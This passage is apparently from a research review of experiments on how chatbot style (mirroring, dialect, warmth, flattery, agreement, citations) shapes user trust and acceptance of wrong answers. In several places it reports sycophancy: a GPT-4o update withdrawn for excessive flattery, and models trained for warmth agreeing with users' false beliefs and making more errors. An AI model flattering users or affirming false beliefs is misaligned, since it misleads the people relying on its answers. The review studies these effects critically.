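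In the first experiment, GPT-4 played an anxious character in one conversation and a calm one in the other. The 89 people in the analysis generally preferred the calm character, which had an average score of 0.61, compared with −0.20 for the anxious one. But the more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious character (a correlation of 0.30). Their anxiety had no significant relation to how they felt about the calm one. The second experiment, with 97 people in the analysis, showed the same pattern for extraversion. More extraverted people felt closer to an extraverted chatbot (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts felt no closer than others to an introverted one.

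In the third experiment, participants first filled in a personality questionnaire. One chatbot, running on GPT-4.1, received the participant's own profile, and the other received its exact opposite. People felt closer to the chatbot with their own profile (d = 0.57), and 64 per cent rated it higher.

That result may reflect a general preference for pleasant chatbots rather than similar ones. The opposite of a kind, outgoing person is a cold, withdrawn one, and the mirroring chatbots did send far more positive messages. If everyone prefers a pleasant chatbot, agreeable people will prefer their mirror and disagreeable people their opposite, so preference for the mirror should rise with agreeableness. Castiello and colleagues found this, along with a similar relationship for extraversion in one of their two analyses. The first two experiments are better evidence for an effect of similarity because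 everyone met the same two characters, and a general liking for cheerful chatbots can't explain why anxious people felt closer to the anxious one.

These experiments don't show that copying someone's wording has the same effect. The characters differed in topic as well as style. The anxious one wrote about worry, and the extraverted one about adventures and climbing. In the first two experiments, the researchers limited the model's memory to stop its character drifting towards the participant's language. They also told participants that the aim was to see whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which invites people to look for similarities.

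*Vibe Check* (2025) measured both trust and perceived intelligence. Participants, 50 per condition, did practical tasks with the help of chatbots that had different personalities, and the study calculated how similar each person was to their chatbot. People who were more similar to their chatbot tended to trust it more and rate it as more intelligent. But beyond the effect of the chatbot's own personality, similarity explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in trust, which was barely statistically significant, and 1.8 per cent of the variation in perceived intelligence, which was not significant.

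### Imitating a group's dialect

A chatbot could also adopt a way of speaking common in a group the user belongs to. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied 498 speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. They also studied 487 speakers of queer slang, a vocabulary associated with LGBTQ+ communities.

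Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. A simulated chatbot offered suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's dialect for the other. Each time, participants could use the chatbot's response or work out the answer themselves, and reliance was the share of responses they used. The results below cover the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect, with d in brackets where the difference was significant.

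| Outcome | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.245) |
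| Social presence | No significant difference | Higher with queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on the chatbot that used standard English, but for queer slang speakers the difference was small (0.08) and not significant. These participants had a stronger sense of someone being there when the chatbot used their slang, but they didn't trust it more. Greater social presence doesn't necessarily increase trust or reliance.

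In this experiment, reliance meant deferring to the chatbot without seeing its answer. The suggestions consisted only of a friendly opening and a phrase such as "I would say it's". Participants had no particular claim to judge, so the experiment can't show whether dialect leads people to accept wrong answers.

Imitating a group's dialect might backfire when matching an individual would not, for several reasons. A chatbot that matches an individual responds to what that person has just written, but here participants clicked buttons, and the chatbot used phrases the researchers had prepared for the whole group. People who speak a dialect at home may not use it with a computer, and those who do may use it sparingly. One participant commented, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly."

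Using a dialect can also imply that the speaker belongs to a community, whereas repeating a word such as "rotten" from someone's last message doesn't. Basoah and colleagues suggest that African American English signals a membership that a program can't have, so a chatbot that uses it may seem to be appropriating or mocking the culture. Some participants said as much. Others objected that the dialect was wrong for the task or sounded unprofessional. They may have absorbed a wider prejudice that treats standard English as the language of competent people, or they may just have expected a computer to use standard English.

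Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups may differ because many people learn African American English from their families as a first language, whereas most queer slang speakers pick it up later, and it varies more with age. However, they did not design the experiment to compare the two groups. This kind of adaptation does not always fail. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites a study in which multilingual users preferred a chatbot that copied each user's own mixing of languages.

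### Perceived competence and acceptance of wrong answers

Spillner and Wenig's experiment appears to be the only published one to vary only how closely a chatbot matched users' words and sentence structure and then measure its perceived competence. They found no difference in how much the chatbot seemed to know. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such matching makes people accept wrong answers. To measure trust, Brandt and Wang asked participants whether Kagami was capable, but they combined the answers with those to questions about honesty and good intentions.

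McMahon's experiment, an undergraduate thesis with 20 participants, comes closest to testing acceptance. Each participant had six short debates with GPT-4o mini on statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide", and the model always argued against the participant's view. McMahon instructed it to match the participant's style in three debates and to avoid that style in the other three. The matching version repeated about twice the share of the participant's words, though LSM scores differed only slightly (0.58 against 0.52).

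On a 100-point scale, participants moved an average of 5.7 points towards the matching version's position and 7.2 points towards the other version's. They trusted the matching version more (3.08 against 2.79 out of 5), but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants found the matching version's arguments easier to understand and its conversations less demanding. This resembles Spillner and Wenig's finding that matching reduced effort, though McMahon asked many questions and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

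McMahon suggests that the non-matching version may have seemed more expert. Its instructions let it write formally, as an analyst or a policy adviser, and emphasize evidence. The matching version had to repeat participants' words, which may have weakened its arguments. Both explanations are guesses, since McMahon did not ask participants about expertise. The debates were also about opinions, so a change of mind could not count as accepting an error.

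A better experiment would separate the effect of matching from the effect of the style itself. A chatbot that matches a formal user becomes formal, and readers may associate formality with competence whoever the user is. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), eight chatbot personalities that did not adapt to the user received significantly different competence ratings, but people's trust in them did not differ significantly. Warmth creates a similar problem because a chatbot that matches a friendly user becomes friendlier. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the findings on warmth as mixed. Researchers could address both problems by giving formal and informal users the same set of formal and informal answers. If matching matters, each group should respond better to its own style, regardless of which style people prefer on average.

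The experiment would also need both right and wrong answers, with the same content in every style. Participants would rate the chatbot's knowledge and decide whether to follow each answer.

Such a study would have to be large. A study with 25 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.8. Detecting a d of 0.2, which is closer to what Basoah and colleagues found for trust, would take nearly 400 people in each group. Spillner and Wenig's result is therefore compatible with a small or even moderate effect of word matching on perceived competence, in either direction.

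## Experiments on friendly and agreeable chatbots

A chatbot can be friendly without borrowing the user's words. It can write warmly, compliment the user or agree with the user's opinions. Warmth and compliments change an answer's tone, but agreement can change its content. If someone with a cold asks about antibiotics, the chatbot could open warmly with "I'm so sorry, colds are miserable", or with a compliment such as "What a sensible thing to ask before you see a doctor", and then give the correct answer. But if the user has said that antibiotics are sure to work and the chatbot agrees, its answer is wrong.

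Sycophantic chatbots often combine all three. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, mention a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Experiments can separate these features, and some also tested whether people accept wrong answers, which most studies of matched wording did not.

### Warmth and wrong answers

For *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers. Others saw warm versions of the same answers, with emojis, emotional words, an opening compliment ("Amazing question!") and a closing offer of more help. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another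 chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (a logistic coefficient of 0.72, p = 0.030). A participant with a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with the neutral version would have about a 67 per cent chance of agreeing with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with anything from an 8 per cent increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold increase.

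The paper emphasises the wrong answers, but the coefficient for right answers was almost as large (0.66) and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth probably made people readier to accept whatever the chatbot told them, since the two coefficients are too close to suggest that it worked differently for right and wrong answers.

The researchers call the effect of warmth on reliance indirect, because warmth had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right or on whether they opened other pages. More agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers need not reduce accuracy by much, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong ones. The researchers suggest that participants who found conflicting sources sided with the warm chatbot without noticing why. Only seven people mentioned its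 warmth when asked how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test its steps, so "indirect" is the researchers' interpretation. The extension recorded which pages participants opened but not what they read there, and people may notice a cheerful tone without mentioning it in a survey.

Checking answers depended mainly on the participant. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more opened ordinary pages less often, but the survey measured trust at the end, so the experiment could have affected it. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1 per cent of the ordinary pages visited. Opening more ordinary pages didn't predict more correct answers.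 The researchers had chosen questions on which popular sources conflict, so checking may work better for everyday questions.

Participants' existing views mattered at least as much as the chatbot's tone. A difference of one standard deviation in trust had about the same effect on agreement with wrong answers as the warm style did. An increase of one standard deviation in how hard people thought the question was for a chatbot had a much larger effect, cutting the odds of agreement by about 85 per cent. But people who thought the question was harder for a chatbot also rejected more of its right answers.

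### A colleague's voice and an official voice

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, found much larger differences among 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women support mothers and newborns in their own communities, often several kilometres from a supervisor. The researchers showed them mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices. The first was neutral, the second reported what most health workers in the area did, the third was presented as a friend and passed on what a particular colleague had said or done, and the fourth cited the health department's guidelines.

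Each worker judged two answers to routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and two to difficult ones, where official advice clashed with local conditions. One difficult question was what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a clinic but her family objects. Half the answers were wrong. On the routine questions, the workers said they would follow 84.7 per cent of the right answers and 58.7 per cent of the wrong ones. The table gives these percentages for each voice.

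| Voice | Routine, right | Routine, wrong | Difficult, right | Difficult, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8 | 55.6 | 85.7 | 53.3 |
| Most local health workers | 86.7 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| A colleague ("friend") | 75.0 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| Health department | 90.5 | 9.1 | 88.9 | 7.1 |

The workers liked the friendly version best, choosing it in 53 of its 61 comparisons with another version. They chose the version that sounded like the health department in only 11 of 61. Yet the official version helped them tell right advice from wrong, which they could not do with the friendly one. One worker explained that when the friendly version confirmed something she did every day, she agreed without stopping to think. Another, who already knew the right answer, saw the mistake because the official style made her slow down and compare.

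These percentages come from small groups. For wrong answers to routine questions, they represent 18 out of 20 for the friend and 1 out of 11 for the health department. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the exact percentages could easily change in another sample. The workers also saw only a single exchange and said what they would do, but did not act on the advice.

A friendly tone is probably not the main reason for the result. The friend offered a colleague's experience, which can be good evidence of what will work in a dispute with a family. Wadhwa et al. accept that trusting colleagues usually serves these workers well. The danger is that a chatbot can imitate a colleague without having her experience or being answerable for its advice.

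The workers could also recognise some wrong answers more easily than others. They had trained on the department's guidelines, so they could spot a false statement about them, but they had no such way to check what a colleague had said. A patient who has never read the guidelines might find the official voice more misleading. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whom a chatbot appears to speak for than about warmth in general.

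### Agreement with and without compliments

To study agreement, Sun and Wang had 224 American adults discuss their opinions on driverless cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Every version began with a balanced overview. Two then argued for whatever the participant believed, and the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version praised the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other stayed neutral and formal.

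Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale. When it paid compliments, it seemed less authentic if it agreed with participants (3.55) than if it presented both sides (4.03). Without compliments, the pattern reversed (4.09 for agreement and 3.71 for both sides), and this interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust in a chatbot that doesn't pay compliments and lowers trust in one that does.

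The conclusion about trust is less secure than the one about authenticity. It relies on a statistical path from the chatbot's behaviour through perceived authenticity to trust, and the paper reports no direct comparison of trust across the four groups. Other paths ran in the opposite direction. Participants felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the chatbot agreed with them, which was associated with seeing it as more reliable and expert. Compliments increased social presence (4.10 against 3.56), which was also associated with more trust. For a chatbot that both flatters and agrees, one path lowers trust while others raise it, so the overall effect is unclear. The order of the steps is also an assumption, as in the study of AI presenters by Huo and colleagues.

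It is also unclear how much of the result comes from praise, because the versions with compliments scored only slightly higher for seeming complimentary, friendly and encouraging (4.97 against 4.81). The neutral versions were more formal too, so participants may have found it odder for a chatty program to change its position than for a formal one.

Participants' comments support the idea that flattery can make users doubt a chatbot's agreement. Twenty-six people who used the version that flattered and agreed with them expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". By contrast, a man whose neutral chatbot agreed with him thought it did so because he was making good points. When a chatbot agrees without praise, users have less reason to suspect that it would have agreed with the opposite view too.

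An exploratory analysis fits this explanation. Among participants who began with a positive or negative view of driverless cars, 72.9 per cent kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral, agreeing chatbot, compared with 57.1 per cent after talking to the neutral chatbot that presented both sides. But attitudes did not change significantly overall, and Sun and Wang advise caution about the size of the effect.

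The experiment cannot show whether a chatbot's agreement leads people to accept errors, because there is no accepted right opinion about driverless cars. A test with factual questions would need some users with true beliefs and some with false ones, since a chatbot that always agrees gives correct answers whenever the user's belief is true.

### Seeming friendly and seeming capable

People who see a chatbot as friendly might also come to see it as competent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found this effect, but it was small. In the study, 115 people with an average age of about 21 completed more than 2,000 interactions with a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.0, discussing biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, instructions to the model set its warmth and competence at a minimal,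 medium or maximal level, in every combination. The table shows how much participants' ratings rose on a seven-point scale when one quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Rating | Rise with more warmth | Rise with more competence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.60 | 2.31 |
| Perceived competence | 0.40 | 2.97 |
| Perceived warmth | 2.83 | 0.86 |
| Human-likeness | 1.31 | No significant effect |

Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. Seeming competent also made a chatbot seem warmer, more than seeming warm made it seem competent. Almost all the gain in trust from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, and people trusted an effusive chatbot no more than a moderately friendly one. Warmth did not increase trust significantly more for a competent chatbot than for an incompetent one, so it did not help people tell the two apart.

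The comparison between warmth and competence is somewhat biased against warmth, because instructions to be less competent probably made the answers worse, which would justify trusting them less. Participants also only rated the chatbot and did not have to decide whether to act on its answers.

The other 57 participants used chatbots that showed different amounts of empathy. More cognitive empathy (working out what someone is thinking or feeling) raised trust by 0.50 points and perceived competence by 0.80. More affective empathy (sharing the feeling) had no significant effect on either. Understanding someone's problem is part of giving a good answer, so cognitive empathy may have raised trust by making the chatbot seem more capable. However, participants did not clearly distinguish the two kinds, as instructing the chatbot to show affective empathy raised ratings of its cognitive empathy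 slightly more than instructing it to show cognitive empathy did.

A friendly manner can also help people complete a task. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map with directions from a chatbot that was either friendly or direct. Users of the friendly chatbot succeeded more often (76 per cent, compared with 62 per cent) and were more satisfied with the conversation (d = 0.36), but they did not rate the chatbot as significantly more helpful or natural.

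The friendly version's advantage may come from its extra help rather than its tone. It repeated directions when someone seemed confused and occasionally mentioned nearby landmarks, either of which could help a lost user. Another 158 people, who received written step-by-step directions instead of a chatbot, had the highest success rate. Both versions of the chatbot gave a correct route, so the experiment cannot show whether people would follow wrong directions from a friendly chatbot.

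Other findings, mostly reported second-hand in these papers, are mixed. Derner and colleagues cite a finding that how human a task-oriented chatbot seems depends more on precise language than on emotional expression. Kadambi and colleagues found almost the reverse, that warmth made their chatbot seem more human and competence did not. Both findings concern how human a chatbot seems, which is different from how competent it seems.

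*The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which people were more likely to accept a chatbot if it sounded competent, but not if it sounded warm. It also cites one in which people trusted an extraverted financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Sounding competent seems to matter more than sounding warm, but it can be just as misleading. For example, "Antibiotics shorten a cold by 2.1 days" is more precise than "by about two days" but no more accurate, because antibiotics don't shorten colds.

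### Training for warmth can add errors

In *The Decision to Verify*, the warm and neutral chatbots made the same claims, so any difference came from how people responded to the tone. Training a model to be warm can also change the claims. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the replies rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep their content. They then trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

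With plain questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical ones. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

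A fall in accuracy is a different problem from a misleading impression. If a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 health questions correctly and a user acts on 70 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong, the user acts on 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If a warmer tone raises the share to 80 per cent without changing the answers, the figures become 64 and 16, so the user makes more mistakes but also takes more good advice. If training for warmth instead causes seven more errors and the user's trust stays the same, the figures are about 51 and 19, so the user makes more mistakes and takes less good advice.

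The two problems also call for different tests and remedies. To study impressions, researchers need human participants and answers that differ in tone but not content, while accuracy can be tested without users, on questions with known answers. Helping users judge answers would reduce the harm from a misleading tone, but it would not restore a model's lost accuracy. Developers would have to test accuracy again after changing a model's style, and standard tests may not be enough, since most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on two common tests of knowledge and mathematics.

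Researchers disagree about whether warmth itself causes the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training on these conversations was not harmful in itself. The warm models' shorter replies did not explain the errors either, since a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length.

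*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It argues that the errors may come from differences between the new training data and what the models learned from before, rather than from the tone. To separate the two effects, it adds a comparison with models trained on the same data without any particular tone. The cold models are partial evidence against this objection, since they learned from the same conversations. But as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. A rewriter who is trying to sound kind may drop a correction or soften a warning, and a model trained on the result would learn to do the same. In that case, developers might avoid many of the errors by writing warm examples that keep the corrections.

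Developers can also make a chatbot warm by instructing it to be. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on two of the original models in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Errors increased less than after training, and the increase varied more between models and tasks. When users stated false beliefs, the increase still reached 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

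Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether people accept the extra errors. If warmth also makes users more likely to agree, as it seems to have done in *The Decision to Verify*, the two effects together do more harm. If a chatbot gets 27 of every 100 answers wrong and a user acts on 80 per cent of its answers, the user acts on about 22 wrong ones, compared with 14 at the start.

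## Experiments on adding citations to chatbot answers

The version of the antibiotics answer with citations contains the same wrong sentence as the plain version, plus links to a hospital's website and a medical journal. The links may make the error more persuasive to users who don't open them, but may help users reject it if they open the hospital's page and read that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many users open the cited pages and how clearly those pages address the claim.

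### Why an unopened link might persuade

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, give two reasons why a citation might raise trust even if nobody reads the cited page. One is social proof, the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a guide to what is right. Just as diners may assume that a full restaurant serves good food, users may assume that the cited page's author agrees with the chatbot. This stretches the idea somewhat, because social proof usually concerns what many people do, and a link to one hospital is more like an expert's endorsement.

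The other reason comes from the philosopher Annette Baier. As Ding and colleagues interpret her, trusting people means not monitoring them. A customer who doesn't trust a mechanic, for example, might stay to watch the repair. Citations let users monitor a chatbot, so the theory predicts that users will trust a chatbot more when they can check its answers, but that the users who do check will be the ones who trust it less.

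On this view, being able to check the citations reassures people, which leaves them little reason to check. That is reasonable enough when the author is a person. Another reader may catch someone who cites a page that contradicts them, so even unopened references are some evidence of care. But a chatbot has no reputation to lose in quite the same way, and each answer may have only one reader.

A chatbot can also claim support without a link, using a phrase such as "research shows". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users several mock-ups, one of which used the words "reliable sources agree". Such a phrase offers an endorsement but no easy way to check it. Comparing these phrases with links would help separate the two explanations, since only links let users monitor the chatbot. The chatbot voice that cited official guidelines to health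 workers in Rajasthan falls between a phrase and a link, because the workers knew the guidelines and could check its claims from memory.

### Links and ratings of trust

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each person ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers were up to three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Software found valid citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the answer and taking the top results. For random citations, it used links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking. The citations appeared as small numbers, which showed the web address when participants moved the mouse over them.

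On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant but small, with a d of about 0.16 for one citation and 0.19 for five. The difference between one citation and five was not significant.

The abstract of *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the full results are less striking. The main analysis estimated that valid citations added 0.39 points to trust and that random ones earned 0.27 points less than valid ones. Random citations therefore added about 0.13 points, and the paper reports no direct test of whether this gain differs from zero. When participants checked random citations, they gave those answers an average of 7.55, no better than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The abstract mentions neither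 this result nor the lower trust in random citations than in valid ones.

The gap between valid and random citations is puzzling, because they looked the same until someone checked them. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77 per cent). Even if every check of a random citation had lowered the answer's rating by a full point, the average rating for answers with random citations would have fallen by only about 0.1. Some of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups, such as more generous raters in one group. Chance differences could also explain some of the main result. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although they came from 303 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

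In this experiment, participants counted as checking a citation if they moved the mouse over its number. Some may have done so by accident, especially when there were five numbers. Among participants shown five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 among those shown one. Checking revealed only the page's address. In the antibiotics example, a participant would see that one link leads to a hospital, which looks reassuring even if the page contradicts the answer.

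Participants gave lower ratings to answers they checked, as Baier's idea predicts. They may have checked because they were suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they saw. The abstract describes "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked", which suggests the second explanation, but the data are correlational. After checking a random citation, participants trusted the chatbot's next three answers about as much as before, which counts against a lasting effect of what they saw.

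Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same AI summaries from Google's search results, which answered nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. The groups differed in whether the summaries included links or other additions. Li and Aral averaged five ratings, such as accuracy and completeness, into a trust score from 1 to 7. They also asked whether participants would share the summary with a friend.

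| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links, compared with no links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One faulty link, compared with all links valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Presented as a search result, compared with AI | +0.04 (uncertain) | +0.14 |
| Highlighted uncertainty, compared with no highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Low approval figure, compared with a high one | −0.21 | −0.29 |

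The links increased trust by a d of roughly 0.07, well below what researchers usually call a small effect. The increase was significant for three of the nine questions. It was larger among people with less education.

Participants trusted an answer no less when one of its links was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Li and Aral conclude that links build trust even when they are invalid. But they replaced only one link in each faulty set and left any others valid, whereas all the links in Ding and colleagues' random condition were irrelevant. The result shows that people overlook one bad link, but it doesn't show that a set of invented links would build as much trust as a set of real ones.

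In its original answer to a question about government policies to fight inflation, Google's AI mistakenly included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising spending, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Anyone who opened that article could have discovered the mistake, yet this was one of the three questions on which links significantly increased trust.

The evidence that people distrust text labelled as AI-generated is mixed. Participants trusted the labelled text slightly less than the same text presented as an ordinary search result, and the difference was significant on a standard test. Li and Aral then simulated 500 random reassignments of participants to groups, and chance alone produced a difference that large in 27 per cent of them, so the difference in trust could easily be due to chance. The difference in willingness to share remained significant under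 this check (p = 0.024) and was about as large as the gain from adding links. The search version also had a different layout, so the label may not explain all of that difference.

The same check weakened the evidence that links increase trust, from p < 0.001 to p = 0.030, probably because the standard test treated each person's nine ratings as independent. Ding and colleagues treated ten ratings per person in much the same way, so their results might weaken too.

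Highlighting uncertainty affected trust more than links did. A short explanation of how Google's AI search works made no significant difference on average. In one group, green highlighting marked statements if Google had found similar content online, and orange marked them if it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust overall. Li and Aral write that trust fell whether participants saw both colours or only orange, but it was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the overall fall came from the orange-only answers. Lower trust in those answers may have been justified, because the orange marks covered claims that other pages disputed.

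In another group, each answer came with an invented percentage of users who had found it helpful. A figure between 5 and 35 per cent produced lower trust than one between 65 and 95 per cent. These figures test social proof more directly than links do, because they show how many other people approved of the answer. Average trust across the two versions was about the same as for answers with no figure, so a high figure probably raised trust by about 0.1 points, much as links did. The similarity fits the idea that links work through social proof, but it could be a coincidence.

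These increases in trust may also be short-lived. In a study of 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues tested several ways of showing sources or the chatbot's confidence, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The additions had small effects on people's opinions of the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether its answer was right. Outside an experiment, people often don't learn this. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's advice to take antibiotics for a cold may well credit the pills when they recover, even though antibiotics don't treat colds.

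### Right answers and wrong answers

Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral compared right answers with wrong ones, so their results can't show whether links help users decide which answers to accept. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

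Some answers were a single sentence. Others added an explanation (supporting details in Theta's own words), three links, or both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The first two columns of the table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show how often they would be correct overall if Theta were right half of the time, as it was here, or 90 per cent of the time. The final column assumes that people would react to each kind of answer as they did in the experiment.

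| Added to the answer | Accepted when right (%) | Accepted when wrong (%) | Correct overall, chatbot 50% right | Correct overall, chatbot 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

When answers came without explanations or links, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as warmth also seems to do. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The rise for right answers was not significant on its own, but the effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002).

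The best combination depends on how accurate the chatbot is. When it is right half the time, links without an explanation work best because they prevent the most errors. When it is right 90 per cent of the time, an explanation with links works best because accepting right answers matters more.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised the same participants' average rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though fewer of them accepted the answer. Their confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43. Links can therefore make a wrong answer look better supported to the average reader while leading some readers to reject it. This is a reason not to treat the higher trust ratings in the other two experiments as evidence of overreliance.

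Participants opened at least one link for about 26 per cent of the answers that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63 per cent. Those who had links but didn't open them were correct 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent when there were no links. Checking seems to have helped, although careful people may both open more links and answer more questions correctly.

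Participants who were given links but did not open them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than participants who had no links. This result does not support the view that unopened links increase reliance on wrong answers. However, the comparison was not randomized, because participants chose whether to open the links, and those who already doubted an answer may have seen no need to.

The comments suggest two reasons why links helped. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the linked pages contradicted it. One explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." Another 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no links. Participants saw answers with and without links, so they could treat a missing link as a warning, which would make links look more useful than they are. It would also lead participants to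 reject correct answers without links.

Participants also treated contradictions within explanations as a warning. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil but put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of the other wrong answers with explanations. Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

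### Links to the exact evidence

When a chatbot links to a long web page, the user has to find the relevant sentence. A more precise citation can show the evidence for a particular claim. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that provides such citations for chatbots analysing records of how people use a shopping website. If the chatbot reports that 31.3 per cent of a group of shoppers left before paying, the user can hover over the number to see how the chatbot calculated it. A panel shows which visitors the chatbot counted, how many put something in their basket, and how many went on to the checkout.

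In each of two experiments, 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One third saw only the statements, one third also saw the code behind them, and one third saw the panels. All the statements were right in the first experiment, but four were wrong in the second. One of these was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844.

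| Average perceived accuracy | No evidence | Code | Citation panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, right statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, right statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

These differences are far larger than those in the experiments on ordinary links, and they are in the right direction for both correct and incorrect statements. However, for incorrect statements, the panels also highlighted the claim and the conflicting evidence in red. The panels were also already on the screen, so participants did not have to open them. The experiment therefore tested how people respond when the evidence is already displayed and any error is marked for them.

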